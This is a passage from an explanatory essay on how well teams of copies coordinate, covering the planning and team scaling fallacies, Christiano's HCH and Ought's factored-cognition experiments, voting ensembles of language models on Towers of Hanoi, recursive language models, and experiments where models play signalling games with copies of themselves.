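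Nearly half of the observers mentioned the student's past record, while only one of the 41 students had. Observers were also about four times as likely to mention possible problems. The person doing a task is busy planning it, whereas an observer has to decide whether the plan is believable. This difference in role seems to matter more than having the right information, because observers who saw the student's plans but not the past record still predicted 8.0 days.

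Epley and Dunning found that people predict others' generosity more accurately than their own. Observers predicting completion times also avoid one bias, but they need reliable records to be accurate. The students finished this assignment sooner than they remembered finishing earlier ones, so their record misled the observers. A forecaster who imagines thirty strangers instead of thirty copies of herself would probably be less optimistic, but she would still need to know how long such jobs usually take.

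These studies also measured completion dates rather than hours of work. The computer assignment took about an hour, so the students spent nearly all of the 6.8 days on other things. A copy that started at once and did nothing else would avoid most of that delay. So the planning fallacy is better evidence about people with busy lives than about thirty copies who work on one program all day.

### Forecasts made in a group

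In *Collaborative planning and prediction*, Buehler, Messervey and Griffin (2005) had people forecast how long group projects would take, both individually and through discussion. Both kinds of forecast were too optimistic, but those made through discussion were more so, because discussion focused people's attention on the reasons the work would go well.

Those reasons included the participants' own skill and their teammates' apparent ability, according to *Is your time always running out?* (Jarrett, 2005). People may also have wanted to look positive in front of the group. In one of the three studies, participants underestimated how long a puzzle would take even though the researchers had told them how long other groups had taken. The researchers suggest combining individual forecasts instead of holding a discussion.

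Kahneman's team did write down its forecasts privately, and they were all far too short. Combining private forecasts removes the optimism that discussion adds, but not the optimism everyone started with. Thirty copies of an optimist would all make the same mistake, and their close agreement might make the forecast look reliable.

People sometimes overestimate how long a task will take. In the first study in Messervey's (2002) *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, participants overestimated how long their group would need for a puzzle, perhaps because they had no experience with it. In the next study, Messervey told participants how long the puzzle had taken before and paid them to finish quickly. They underestimated the time, and those who discussed it underestimated it more.

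### Two builders or four

Unlike these studies, *The team scaling fallacy* (Staats, Milkman and Fox, 2012) varied the size of the team. It measured labour in person-minutes, so three people who work for ten minutes use thirty, even if they aren't all busy the whole time. The team scaling fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the labour a job needs by more when the team is larger.

In their first experiment, 267 executive MBA students at UCLA formed 34 teams of two and 33 teams of four. Each team had to build a human figure from 50 LEGO pieces to match a model at the front of the room. The teams had up to thirty minutes to plan before timing began, and only one member could look at the model at a time. If a finished figure didn't match, one member went back to look at the model and reported to the others.

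At the University of Pennsylvania, 178 undergraduates who had seen the instructions and a picture of the figure estimated the average labour for a team of either two or four. They could earn up to $2 for accuracy.

In the second experiment, 80 MBA students at the University of North Carolina built a 188-piece LEGO set in teams of two sizes. Before they knew the size of their own team, they estimated the labour each team size would need. Another 197 undergraduates at Pennsylvania, who would not build anything, made the same estimates.

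| Team | Actual person-minutes | Outsiders' estimate | Builders' own estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, two people | 36.33 | 22.93 | – |
| UCLA, four people | 52.64 | 30.07 | – |
| North Carolina, two people | 72.39 | 50.03 | 34.07 |
| North Carolina, four people | 111.50 | 47.12 | 42.83 |

In North Carolina, teams of four used 1.54 times as much labour as pairs. A pair took about 36 minutes and a team of four about 28, so doubling the team saved less than a quarter of the time. Estimates from 84% of the outsiders and 75% of the builders implied a ratio below 1.54. The outsiders' average estimate of labour was slightly lower for four people than for two, though the difference could be due to chance.

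The builders underestimated a pair's labour by more than the outsiders did, as research on the planning fallacy would suggest. But they were less wrong about the effect of team size, since they at least expected four people to use more labour than two. Staats and colleagues treat this comparison as only suggestive because the builders were MBA students and most of the outsiders were undergraduates.

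The UCLA results are weaker evidence. The outsiders expected a team of four to need 31% more labour than a pair, but it needed 45% more. Their underestimate grew from 13 person-minutes for pairs to 23 for teams of four, though about two thirds of that growth would have occurred if they had guessed 37% too low for both sizes. The difference between the two errors was only just significant in a one-tailed test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. The teams' times varied so much that this difference could easily be chance.

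Twenty of the 67 teams in the UCLA class hadn't finished after thirty minutes of building, and the researchers recorded thirty minutes for each. An unfinished team of four therefore counted as 120 person-minutes and an unfinished pair as 60. The true averages must be higher than those in the table, and the cap makes it hard to tell how much of the gap between pairs and fours came from team size. Teams of four still used more labour than pairs when the researchers left out the unfinished teams. In North Carolina, every team had enough time to finish.

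### Seeing the gains and missing the losses

Heath and Staudenmayer (2000), in *Coordination neglect*, had already argued that people organize work badly because they hold mistaken everyday theories about it. *Coordination Problems in the Theory of the Firm* (Foss, 2010) summarizes some of these mistakes: people dividing up work overlook how the tasks depend on one another, communicate too little, and are poor at translating a problem for someone else. Applied to forecasting, coordination neglect means counting the time a team saves by dividing the work but leaving out the time it needs to join the parts together.

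Staats and colleagues looked for coordination neglect by asking the North Carolina outsiders to explain their estimates. Of the 197 students, 54.3% mentioned a benefit of a larger team and 37.6% mentioned a drawback. When the researchers asked directly how much the benefits and drawbacks had affected the estimates, the students rated the benefits only slightly higher, at 5.45 compared with 5.25 on a scale of one to seven.

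Students who mentioned gains gave lower ratios. If we take the researchers' regression at face value, a typical student who mentioned only gains expected four people to use about a third less labour than two. One who mentioned only losses expected them to use about a fifth more, but the real increase was 54%. So even the students who remembered that coordination takes time underestimated how much.

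Expecting four people to need less total labour isn't absurd, since they can specialize. But some students may have estimated elapsed time instead. The question explained person-minutes with an example, but if a student misunderstood, their answer would have looked like severe coordination neglect.

Staats and colleagues give two reasons for distinguishing the team scaling fallacy from the planning fallacy. First, people show the planning fallacy about their own work, but people with no stake in the LEGO teams also underestimated the effect of team size. Second, the planning fallacy does not explain why the error would grow with team size when the task stays the same. If anything, dividing a job among more people should make forecasters think about its parts in more detail, and earlier research found that thinking this way makes forecasts of individual work more accurate.

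The two errors may therefore need different remedies. Project managers often use a work breakdown structure, a list that splits a project into its smallest practical pieces. This should help a forecaster who has forgotten some pieces. But if the list contains only pieces, she may pay even less attention to fitting them together. Someone planning for thirty copies could list all thirty modules, estimate each one correctly, and still leave out the days needed to get the modules working together.

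### Hundreds of software projects

Students building toys have little practice at estimating labour. Staats and colleagues therefore obtained three years of records from a large software company, which they call SoftCo. Its sales staff estimated the hours each project would take but didn't do the work themselves. They had training, frequent feedback and good reason to be accurate, since a high estimate could lose the contract and a low one could lose the company money. The median project had 12 people and took 5,451 hours of work.

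For each project, the researchers subtracted the estimated hours from the actual hours and divided by the estimate, so a positive result means the work took more hours than SoftCo had expected. They examined how this overrun varied with team size, allowing for the estimated hours and duration, the type of contract and the team's experience.

In an analysis of 594 projects that also adjusted for the customer and the amount of code, each additional team member was associated with an overrun about 0.12 percentage points larger. Without those two adjustments, the increase was 0.19 points across the full set of 1,118 projects. On otherwise similar projects, a team of thirty would therefore exceed its estimate by about two to three and a half percentage points more than a team of twelve. A SoftCo manager told the researchers that even a couple of percentage points could determine whether a project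 made a profit.

The effect is small next to the errors in the LEGO experiments, and SoftCo's median project took 3.9% fewer hours than estimated. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, published by the Project Management Institute, also describes a set of projects with little or no planning fallacy in cost or duration. Their delays were small, and about the same for large projects as for small ones. Organizations with experience and records can apparently avoid much of the optimism that individuals show, although SoftCo's experience hadn't removed the effect of team size.

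It is less clear that team size caused the overruns. Managers sometimes add people to a project because it is late, and SoftCo recorded how many people worked on each project, not how many it had planned to use. Staats and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only the people on each team at the project's midpoint, so late additions are unlikely to explain all of it. But the estimators hadn't known exactly how many engineers would do the work, so some of the overrun may have come from misjudging the size of the team rather than what a team of that size could do.

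### Which losses would remain among copies

In larger human teams, some members work less hard because others share the responsibility, and some suppress other people's ideas to promote their own. This process loss, together with the effort of coordinating, can cancel the advantage of having a group. In brainstorming, people working separately consistently outperform a group of the same size, though many people believe the opposite.

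Shared goals should prevent most conflict among copies, as Dai's argument implied, but the copies might still not work as hard as they could. Thirty copies may all want the program finished, but each would prefer that another copy stay up all night to finish it, because only the copy that stays up gets tired. This loafing disappears completely only if every copy cares as much about the others' rest as about its own.

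Staats and colleagues didn't measure how much of the extra labour in the LEGO teams came from each cause. It could all have arisen without any conflict or loafing. Suppose that s minutes of the job can't be divided, like the three days of deciding what the thirty copies' program should do, and that the rest takes r minutes of labour and divides perfectly. A team of N people is then on the clock for s + r/N minutes, so the total labour is:

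N × (s + r/N) = Ns + r

If s is the time taken by work that can't be shared, and r is the labour needed for the rest, going from two people to four adds 2s to the total labour. In North Carolina it added 39.1 person-minutes, which makes s about 19.6 minutes and r about 33.3 person-minutes. On this account, the extra labour is the time people spend waiting while someone else does a part they can't share, and copies would have to wait just as long.

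Time spent communicating would explain the figures equally well. Suppose the building takes w person-minutes and each pair of teammates spends c person-minutes communicating. A team of N has N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so a team of two has one pair and a team of four has six. The five extra pairs must then account for the 39.1 person-minutes, so c is about 7.8 and w is about 64.6.

| Cause of the extra labour | 1 builder | 2 builders | 4 builders | 30 builders |
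|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the job can't be divided | 53 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes | 21 minutes |
| Every pair has to talk | 65 minutes | 36 minutes | 28 minutes | 116 minutes |

These are elapsed times. Both accounts match the two team sizes in the experiment exactly, as any formula with two adjustable numbers would, but their predictions for thirty builders differ by a factor of more than five. An experiment with teams of two and four therefore provides very little evidence about groups of thirty of any kind. Neither experiment included anyone building alone, so they don't show whether adding a second person helped.

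Copies might talk less, because they would need fewer explanations. If each pair talked half as much, thirty copies would take about 59 minutes, which is still twice as long as four MBA students took. They would save far more time if not every pair talked. If twenty-nine copies each reported only to the thirtieth, there would be 29 conversations instead of 435.

*Rational Inattention and Organizational Focus*, an economic model of teamwork, supports an arrangement of this kind. In the model, each team member handles a specialized task, sees circumstances that the others don't, and has limited attention to give them. When attention is scarce, the team does best if everyone divides theirs evenly among a few leaders. The organization then does a few things very well and the rest less well. This would work for copies too, but they would first have to solve the splitting problem of which of them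 should lead.

Economists disagree about whether coordination would be a problem for perfectly rational people. Foss complained in a post that many textbooks name coordination and motivation as the two basic problems of organization, then devote 95% of their space to motivation. In the comments, Scott Masten objected that coordination is a problem only because people's ability to think and learn is limited. Foss replied that perfectly rational players who know all the rules can still fail to coordinate in a matching problem with two equally good options.

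Masten treated not knowing the other player's choice as a limit on rationality, while Foss treated it as missing information. Their dispute is largely about terminology, and copies would face the problem either way. Another commenter argued that restricting people, instead of just instructing them, makes sense only when they might knowingly act against the team. If so, copies could do without many of the contracts and audits that Dai expected shared values to make unnecessary. They would still need someone to work out the instructions, and scheduling a large project is hard even for a planner who knows everything about it.

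*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* lists other obstacles unrelated to motives. You have to find the person who knows the answer, reach them quickly, and understand what they tell you. Copies should find it easy to understand one another, but if one of them fixed a bug yesterday, the other twenty-nine don't automatically know about the fix or which copy to ask.

The LEGO builders also differed from copies because they were classmates whom the researchers had grouped at random for a single exercise, so they had no time to develop routines. In the UCLA experiment, all-male and all-female teams finished faster than mixed ones. Their similarity might have saved labour, but if the researchers compared person-minutes, the main reason may be that more of the single-sex teams were pairs. Two people drawn at random from that class would be the same sex about 54% of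 the time, compared with about 18% for four people.

Staats and colleagues expect the team scaling fallacy to weaken, and perhaps disappear, when a job consists of modules that connect in only a few well-defined places. A forecaster could then scale up an estimate for one worker with less risk of error, whether the workers were strangers or copies. For jobs that don't divide so neatly, an experiment could distinguish the two accounts in the table by having one builder, then two, four and thirty do the same work. This is expensive with people but practical with AI agents.

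## A tree of copies answering questions: HCH and Ought's experiments

The thirty copies in the earlier examples work for as long as the program takes, and each remembers what it did the day before. *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in 2016), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a group of unlimited size in which a copy may know only the question it is given.

Suppose a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. In effect he is consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano calls this HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH".

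If every copy passes its question on unchanged, no copy does any work. A commenter on the post suggested avoiding this by having each copy answer whatever it can and split anything harder into smaller questions. People who discuss HCH usually give each copy a short time to do this, such as an hour or a day.

### A small tree

One puzzle on Project Euler, a website of mathematical programming puzzles, is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The same puzzle for the number 5 makes a tree small enough to follow. Hugh notices that such a sum can't contain a number bigger than 4. He asks one copy to count the sums that contain a 4, where the remaining numbers must add up to 1, and another copy to count the rest.

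| Who answers | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh | How many ways can you write 5 as a sum of at least two numbers? | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Copy A, for Hugh | How many ways can you make 1 from numbers up to 4? | 1 |
| Copy B, for Hugh | How many ways can you make 5 from numbers up to 3? | 2 + 3 = 5 |
| Copy C, for copy B | How many ways can you make 2 from numbers up to 3? | 2 |
| Copy D, for copy B | How many ways can you make 5 from numbers up to 2? | 3 |

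None of the four copies needs to know what Hugh was trying to find out. Ought, a research organization that tested this method with people, calls it factored cognition, which means breaking the thinking behind a hard question into small pieces that people can handle without knowing the whole problem.

Because the copies are isolated, they repeat one another's work. If they keep splitting the original puzzle until each has a single sum left to count, the tree needs at least 190,569,291 copies at the bottom, one for every sum. But the tree contains fewer than 10,000 different questions, so one person could do the same job by writing each answer in a table and looking it up the next time. Ought built a program, Affable, that stores and reuses people's answers in this way.

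### Why AI researchers were interested

Nobody can copy Hugh, but a developer can train an AI system to imitate him. It's far easier to collect thousands of examples of what a person does in ten minutes than in ten years. The developer could therefore train a model on ten-minute examples, then have several copies work together (amplification) and train a new model to imitate the group (distillation). Each repetition of these two steps should produce a model that imitates a larger tree. Researchers hoped that a system made of imitations of a careful person would keep that person's judgment as it became more capable.

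Christiano thought HCH was the best way he had to define a person's "enlightened judgment" precisely, though he said it had plenty of problems. He didn't know whether such a system could be as capable as the model inside it, but his intuition was that versions that only predict what a person would say probably couldn't be. This matters for safety because developers have a strong incentive to build their systems some other way if splitting up questions wastes too much effort.

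### Imagining a day in the tree

One reader asked Christiano for the hardest problem he could imagine a limited tree solving. Each person would have one day and could ask ten questions, and the tree would have ten levels, so about 1.1 billion people would do three million years of work between them. Christiano guessed "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could refer to one another's documents without copying them out. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that a day isn't long enough to become fluent even in calculus, and asked what people at different levels would typically do with their day.

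Anyone predicting how a tree of their own copies would perform has to self-simulate, since no organization has ever worked like this. Two AI safety researchers tried it. One imagined that his copies would decline to take part. The other felt that a coalition of his copies would do much better than he could alone, once it had time to develop a procedure. The first researcher suspected that most people expect a bureaucracy of their own copies to outperform real ones, and that most of them are wrong, because real bureaucracies consist largely of people much like them.

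### Ten minutes each

Between September and November 2018, Ought ran a relay game, which Goldhaber and Evans describe in *Solving Math Problems by Relay*. A player worked on a Project Euler problem for ten minutes, then handed a shared document and the code to someone who hadn't seen the earlier work. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total and solved four. That 10% success rate looks worse than it is, because many problems got no more time than one person might have needed. The average problem received 72 minutes of work, or about seven turns, and 15 of the 40 had chains of five people or fewer.

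In one case, the right answer took three attempts. In another, the answer after thirteen attempts was off by only 0.00000001, which still counted as unsolved. The longest chain had 41 players, who together spent nearly seven hours on the problem. They made substantial progress, but one faulty line of code survived to the end because it was hard to find in ten minutes.

A player who commented on the report sometimes opened ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spent the whole turn reading. They made the most progress when the task in the notes was self-contained, such as a fast test for prime numbers. The player compared the game to returning to one's own project after dropping it and finding the notes inadequate. Exact copies would probably have had the same trouble, because they would think alike but not remember one another's turns.

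Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that a relay of inexperienced players is "probably less efficient" at these problems than one person. They hadn't compared the two rigorously, and players might have improved with practice. Goldhaber later wrote that the experiment settled little about factored cognition, because he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software had caused the poor results.

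Before anyone played, the researcher who felt optimistic about a coalition of himself had guessed that ten-minute turns would make one hard problem take more than fifty times as long, because explaining an idea is difficult even when the listener is your own copy. His optimism about copies depended on giving them more time.

Ought's other experiments were closer to HCH. They used its Mosaic software, which arranged questions in a tree. *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) describes seven one-hour sessions with seven to ten people each, from AI organizations such as OpenAI. In all but one session, participants answered reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and they usually had 90 seconds for each piece. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the groups at least one to two hours. The groups solved only a few, though Ought thought they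 could have solved many or all with more time.

The 90-second limit also made people frantic, so Ought came to prefer limiting how much each person could read and write, for example to 400 characters. Participants also needed shared norms, such as whether to hand back time they couldn't use. Ought tentatively concluded in the update that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions probably hadn't reached its hardest part.

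### Would a bigger tree do better?

An engineer with long experience of ten-person design teams doubted that splitting the work into smaller pieces among more people would help. Members of those teams had to explain things to one another constantly, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be a different algorithm, and only someone who understood both would see it. The engineer expected the project to collapse if a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, because nobody would understand it well enough to do their own part. Defenders of HCH reply that it can use as many copies as it needs, so a tree can produce an enormous amount of explanation. But a copy with only an hour to work can't read a week's worth of explanation.

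In principle, any task a computer can do can be split among people, because a large enough tree of people, each acting as a single switch, could run any program. Derek Elkins, an engineer at Ought, demonstrated something similar with the software Affable. After people had worked through two small expressions in the lambda calculus, a minimal programming language, Affable could evaluate every other expression without their help. However, a person acting as a switch doesn't know what the program is doing, so this kind of tree loses the human judgment that made HCH attractive. HCH needs splits that people understand for nearly every problem, since one piece that nobody can split blocks every answer that depends on it.

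Errors can also spread upward, even if every copy is honest. Copies near the top see only the answers that others have chosen to pass on, and a persuasive wrong answer may be passed on more often than a dull correct one. If one answer in a million were wrong but very convincing, a tree of 1.1 billion people would produce about 1,100 such answers. A commenter imagined an extreme case, an answer that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano accepted that when questions can lead back to themselves, the definition of HCH doesn't exclude bad outcomes, and that someone would have to rule them out.

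Defenders of HCH doubt that companies or short experiments reveal much about it. Copies would share one another's aims, as in Dai's argument about firms run by AGI. They could also learn a procedure once, whereas a company has to teach it to every employee. The trees would also be far larger than any human organization. If each copy can ask two questions, a hundred rounds of amplification and distillation approximate a tree of 2¹⁰⁰ agents. Such a tree might use methods that no small group could.

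Critics answer that organizations seem to coordinate worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend a failing plan by saying it would work at a size nobody can test. This makes the argument from size hard to judge. The argument about shared procedures is better because researchers can train or instruct copies of a language model and measure the result.

### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, gave copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player must move a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier research, leading models working alone usually succeeded with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with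 more.

In this system, each copy made only one move. It saw the disks' positions, the previous move and a rule for choosing the next one. It returned its move and the new positions, which went to the next copy. Several copies attempted each step, and the system accepted a move once it had three more votes than any alternative.

The researchers worked out how much voting helps. Let p be the chance that a copy gets a step right, and assume the worst case, in which all the wrong votes go to the same wrong move. If the system needs a lead of k votes, the chance of completing s steps without an error is:

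P(no errors) = [1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ]⁻ˢ

With one mistake in every thousand attempts, the formula gives these chances of finishing all 1,048,575 moves:

| Lead needed | Chance of finishing without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 vote, which means no error correction | practically zero |
| 2 votes | 35% |
| 3 votes | 99.9% |

The real system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

The formula assumes that copies make mistakes independently, but they might easily make the same ones. When GPT-4.1 mini was run twice on 10,000 random steps, it got no step wrong both times. But a few steps in the full run were much harder than the rest, and one needed 18 votes before the right move won. Meyerson and colleagues discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words), because the model tended to produce such answers when it was confused. This reduced the number of steps on which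 the first two votes were both wrong.

The copies also had an advantage that Ought's players lacked, because someone had already divided the problem for them. Under the rule, a copy moves the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve that disk, and otherwise makes the only legal move that doesn't involve it. Following the rule requires no plan and no history beyond the last move, so each copy received all the information it needed. Each step also had one right answer, so the copies' votes could be counted exactly, which is much harder with suggestions for how to approach an unfamiliar problem.

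Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a strategy) from execution (carrying it out), and they designed the experiment to test execution. Insight may not have been much of an obstacle here, since language models most often suggest this same rule when nobody gives them one. The researchers leave open whether anyone can find a suitable way to split other important problems.

They also tried a smaller experiment that was more like HCH. Copies of GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply large numbers by splitting the task in two, splitting the parts again, and voting on both the splits and the answers. With enough votes, they solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers, better than one agent alone. The copies chose the splits themselves, but children learn a way to break up a multiplication in school, so this is still much easier than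 a problem nobody has solved.

### Models that choose their own splits

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model decide how to divide a document too long for it to handle well. The model can't read the whole document directly. It writes code to search and cut up the text, and can call other models to work on the pieces. At greater depths, those helpers can call helpers of their own. These are the scores for GPT-5, out of 100:

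| Method | Questions about a code repository | Combining facts from a long list | Combining facts about pairs in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reading the text itself | 24.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Code but no helpers | 58.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Most of the improvement on the code questions came before the model had any helpers. The task with pairs is better evidence that deeper trees help, since every extra level raised the score, but it had only 20 questions. Zhang and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the helpers, not copies of GPT-5. With another model, Qwen3-Coder, adding a level of helpers reduced the score on the code questions from 66 to 56.

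A small replication was less encouraging. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested two open models on 20 questions per condition. On the task of combining facts from a long list, Kimi K2 scored 86.6 alone, 60.0 with one level of helpers and 55.0 with two. DeepSeek v3.2 scored 0, 42.1 and 33.7 in the same conditions. The zero exaggerates the benefit of helpers, because Wang inspected DeepSeek's answers and found that it had reached the right ones but hadn't given them in the required format.

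Both models had perfect scores on a simple search task when working alone, but helpers lowered those scores. With two levels of helpers, DeepSeek's average time rose from 3.6 seconds to 344.5. One question asked for the "special magic numbers" in a text, meaning numbers the testers had hidden there. With two levels of helpers, DeepSeek instead listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. A model that had kept the text in view would have been less likely to make this mistake.

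Sometimes, though, a copy does better when it can't see the rest of the work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, compared two ways of training a model to solve problems in steps. One model saw everything it had written so far. The other started each subproblem without seeing its earlier work and passed back only the answer, as in HCH. On problems like those in training, the first model caught up with the second once it had enough examples. On modestly longer problems, the first model's accuracy collapsed, while the second stayed accurate on much longer ones.

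Yang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. If earlier results stay visible and one happens to equal the final answer in the training problems, a model can learn to copy it instead of doing the calculation. A model that sees only "square 4" has no earlier result to copy. This advantage depends on the subproblem containing everything needed to solve it, which is true of squaring 4 but not of finding a faulty line in a program that forty other people have edited.

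Everyday requests are often more like the faulty program, because people leave some requirements unstated. *OneDayAgent* (2026), a system for long everyday tasks, therefore compromises. It splits a request into an ordered list of pieces, which the model works on one at a time, but keeps the original request as an overall aim that every piece must serve.

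## Language models playing games with copies of themselves

The copies that solved the Towers of Hanoi puzzle followed a rule, so they never had to guess what another copy would do. Other researchers have tested copies that have no such rule and can't talk to each other. Each copy has to predict what its partner will do, and the easiest way is to work out what it would do itself. Hayler and colleagues tested such copies on a game small enough to work out by hand.

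### Cat and Dog

Two players, Alice and Bob, share all their gains and losses. A wall separates them, and on Alice's side there is either a cat or a dog. Bob can't see the animal. They win 10 points if he names it correctly and lose 10 if he doesn't.

Alice moves first. She can turn on a light on Bob's side of the wall or leave it off, without losing points either way. She can give up 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and name it, so they are certain to end up with 5 points. She can also end the game and take 1 point. If Bob doesn't trust the light, he can take half a point instead of guessing.

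Bob could learn everything he needs to know from the light, but only if both players give it the same meaning. "On" might mean cat or dog. The two conventions are equally good, and the rules don't favor either.

Let m be the chance that Alice and Bob use the same convention. If Alice signals and Bob guesses, they earn on average

10m − 10(1 − m) = 20m − 10

Removing the wall earns 5, so signalling is better only when m is above 75%.

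If Alice and Bob are copies and each independently adopts "on means cat" with probability p, they match with probability p² + (1 − p)². This exceeds 0.75 only when p is above about 0.85 or below about 0.15.

| Chance that each copy adopts "on means cat" | Copies match | Average points from signalling |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 58% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 68% | 3.6 |
| 85.4% | 75% | 5 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 8.1 |
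| 100% | 100% | 10 |

Two copies of a player would still do better to pay for the wall even if that player gives the light the same meaning four times out of five, which the player might consider a firm habit.

The calculation assumes that Alice follows one convention or the other, but some models follow neither. Hayler and colleagues put each model in Alice's position 100 times with each animal. Grok 4.1 Fast and Qwen3-Max-Thinking turned on the light regardless of which animal they saw. A light that is always on gives Bob no information, so he is right half the time whatever he guesses, and the pair averages zero. Grok 4.1 Fast averaged close to that, at −0.75 points, in 100 games with its own copies. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about three quarters of the time and averaged 4.5 points with its copies.

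A likely explanation is that each run considers only the animal it is shown. A model shown a cat treats turning the light on as the natural signal for a cat, without taking into account that it would also have turned the light on for a dog.

### Telling a model that its partner is a copy

In the standard instructions, the researchers tell the model that they will pair it with independently built agents, so removing the wall is the sensible choice. Signalling should be safer when the partner is a copy, provided the model interprets the light consistently. Hayler and colleagues therefore added a truthful statement that the partner was "an identical instance of yourself" in the other role.

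GPT-5.2 then removed the wall only about 5% of the time and otherwise turned the light on, whichever animal it saw. At that rate, a pair would average less than one point even if Bob never risked a guess. When the animal was a dog, two much smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, went from removing the wall more than 95% of the time to only about half the time. In Bob's position, they also guessed more often where they had previously taken the half point.

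The new instruction gave the models a good reason to expect their partner to think as they did. It made them more willing to rely on a shared convention but didn't give them one. The reasoning resembles superrationality, Hofstadter's assumption that equally rational players will reach the same answer, but it fails here because neither meaning of the light is more correct than the other.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded with its own copies because it consistently used "on" for cat. It showed no special insight into its partner. In one game as Alice, it wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, "which makes this risky", and then chose the one it considered usual. Its partner in that game, GPT-5.2, called the opposite meaning "the natural convention" and guessed wrong. Either explanation would have seemed reasonable on its own, so a model's explanation is poor evidence of whether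 its copies will agree. Running the model many times with both animals provides much better evidence.

Newer models don't behave alike either. Hayler and colleagues measured how often three of them removed the wall under the standard instructions, at different settings for how much the model reasons before answering:

| Model | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% | 6% | 11% |
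| Claude Opus 5 | 0% | 13% | 74% |
| Grok 4.5 | 26% | 46% | 49% |

More reasoning made all three models more cautious, Claude Opus 5 most of all. It made the smaller GPT-5 mini less cautious, and that model's average score fell from 3.2 points at the low reasoning setting to 0.9 at the high one. Its longer reasoning was more likely to produce a convention that its partner didn't share. GPT-5.6 Sol is more capable than GPT-5.2 but removed the wall far less often.

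A low figure in the table doesn't prove failure, since Gemini 3 Pro also signalled and did well with its copies. The figures don't show whether these models used the light consistently, and nobody told the models that their partner was a copy. Findings about one version may not apply to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored exactly 5, the score for removing the wall, in all twenty of its games as Alice.

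### One program or two

In another version of the experiment, each model wrote a program before the game began that could play both Alice's part and Bob's. Researchers can then distinguish between a program playing against itself and a program playing against another that the same model wrote on a separate occasion. The table gives the average points for each pairing.

| Model | One program plays both parts | Two programs by the same model | Programs by different models |
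|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.0 | 10.0 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.6 | 9.5 | −3.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 10.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2 | −7.5 | 1.2 |
| Average | 9.8 | 2.4 | −0.5 |

A single program always uses the same meaning for the light, so every model did well in the first column. Pairs of programs by the same model did much worse on average. The middle column is based on only three pairs per model, so the individual scores are rough, but the differences between models are large.

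Many of the programs chose a convention by putting things in order, but they didn't all use the same order. Some listed the animals alphabetically and the states of the light as "on" and "off", then matched the first item in each list, so "on" meant cat. Others treated the light as a binary digit, with "off" as 0, so "off" meant cat. In German, the alphabetical rule would make "on" mean dog, because *Hund* comes before *Katze*.

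GPT-5.2's programs nearly always agreed with one another, although as a live player it turned the light on for both animals. The difference may arise because writing a program for the whole game forces a model to decide what to do with a cat and what to do with a dog. Someone running a team of copies could have one copy write the plan for everyone, so that the team uses identical plans instead of relying on separate runs of the model, which may differ.

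### More than one round

Copies do far better when they can learn from earlier rounds. Hayler and colleagues also tested a ten-round game with the same payoffs, in which colored levers replace the animals and shapes replace the light. After one or two rounds, the players can see what a shape has meant so far and keep using it that way. Always revealing the answer would earn 50 of a possible 100 points. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 95.8, and pairs of GPT-5.2 averaged 82.7. Grok had done no better than guessing in the one-round game, so a forecast based on that game would have badly underestimated how well its copies coordinate over repeated rounds.

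Hayler and colleagues wrote a general rule telling models to avoid any signal whose meaning could just as well be reversed. The rule helped in the one-round game, where both Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2 then scored 5 points every time. It hurt in the ten-round game, where both fell to exactly 50 points, because it also kept them from establishing a convention that would have helped.

The rule also hurt performance in a splitting problem. Two agents have to cross a bridge that collapses if both stay on it for more than one turn in a row, so one must go first while the other waits. Without the rule, pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast failed to cross in reasonable time, or at all, in 14% of games. With the rule, they failed in 30%, often because each waited for the other to step onto the bridge.

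Hayler and colleagues describe a similar case on a real road, a 2024 video in which two driverless Waymo cars met at a narrow passage and hesitated, each yielding to the other. This caution works well with human drivers, who will usually take the gap, but it fails when the other car is just as cautious.

### Florida or Ontario

Neither convention stands out in Cat and Dog, but many matching problems have an answer that seems more obvious than the rest, which economists call a focal point. Aharon and colleagues gave language models 28 multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They used three sets of instructions: pick any option, guess what a partner picked, or try to choose the same option as a partner.

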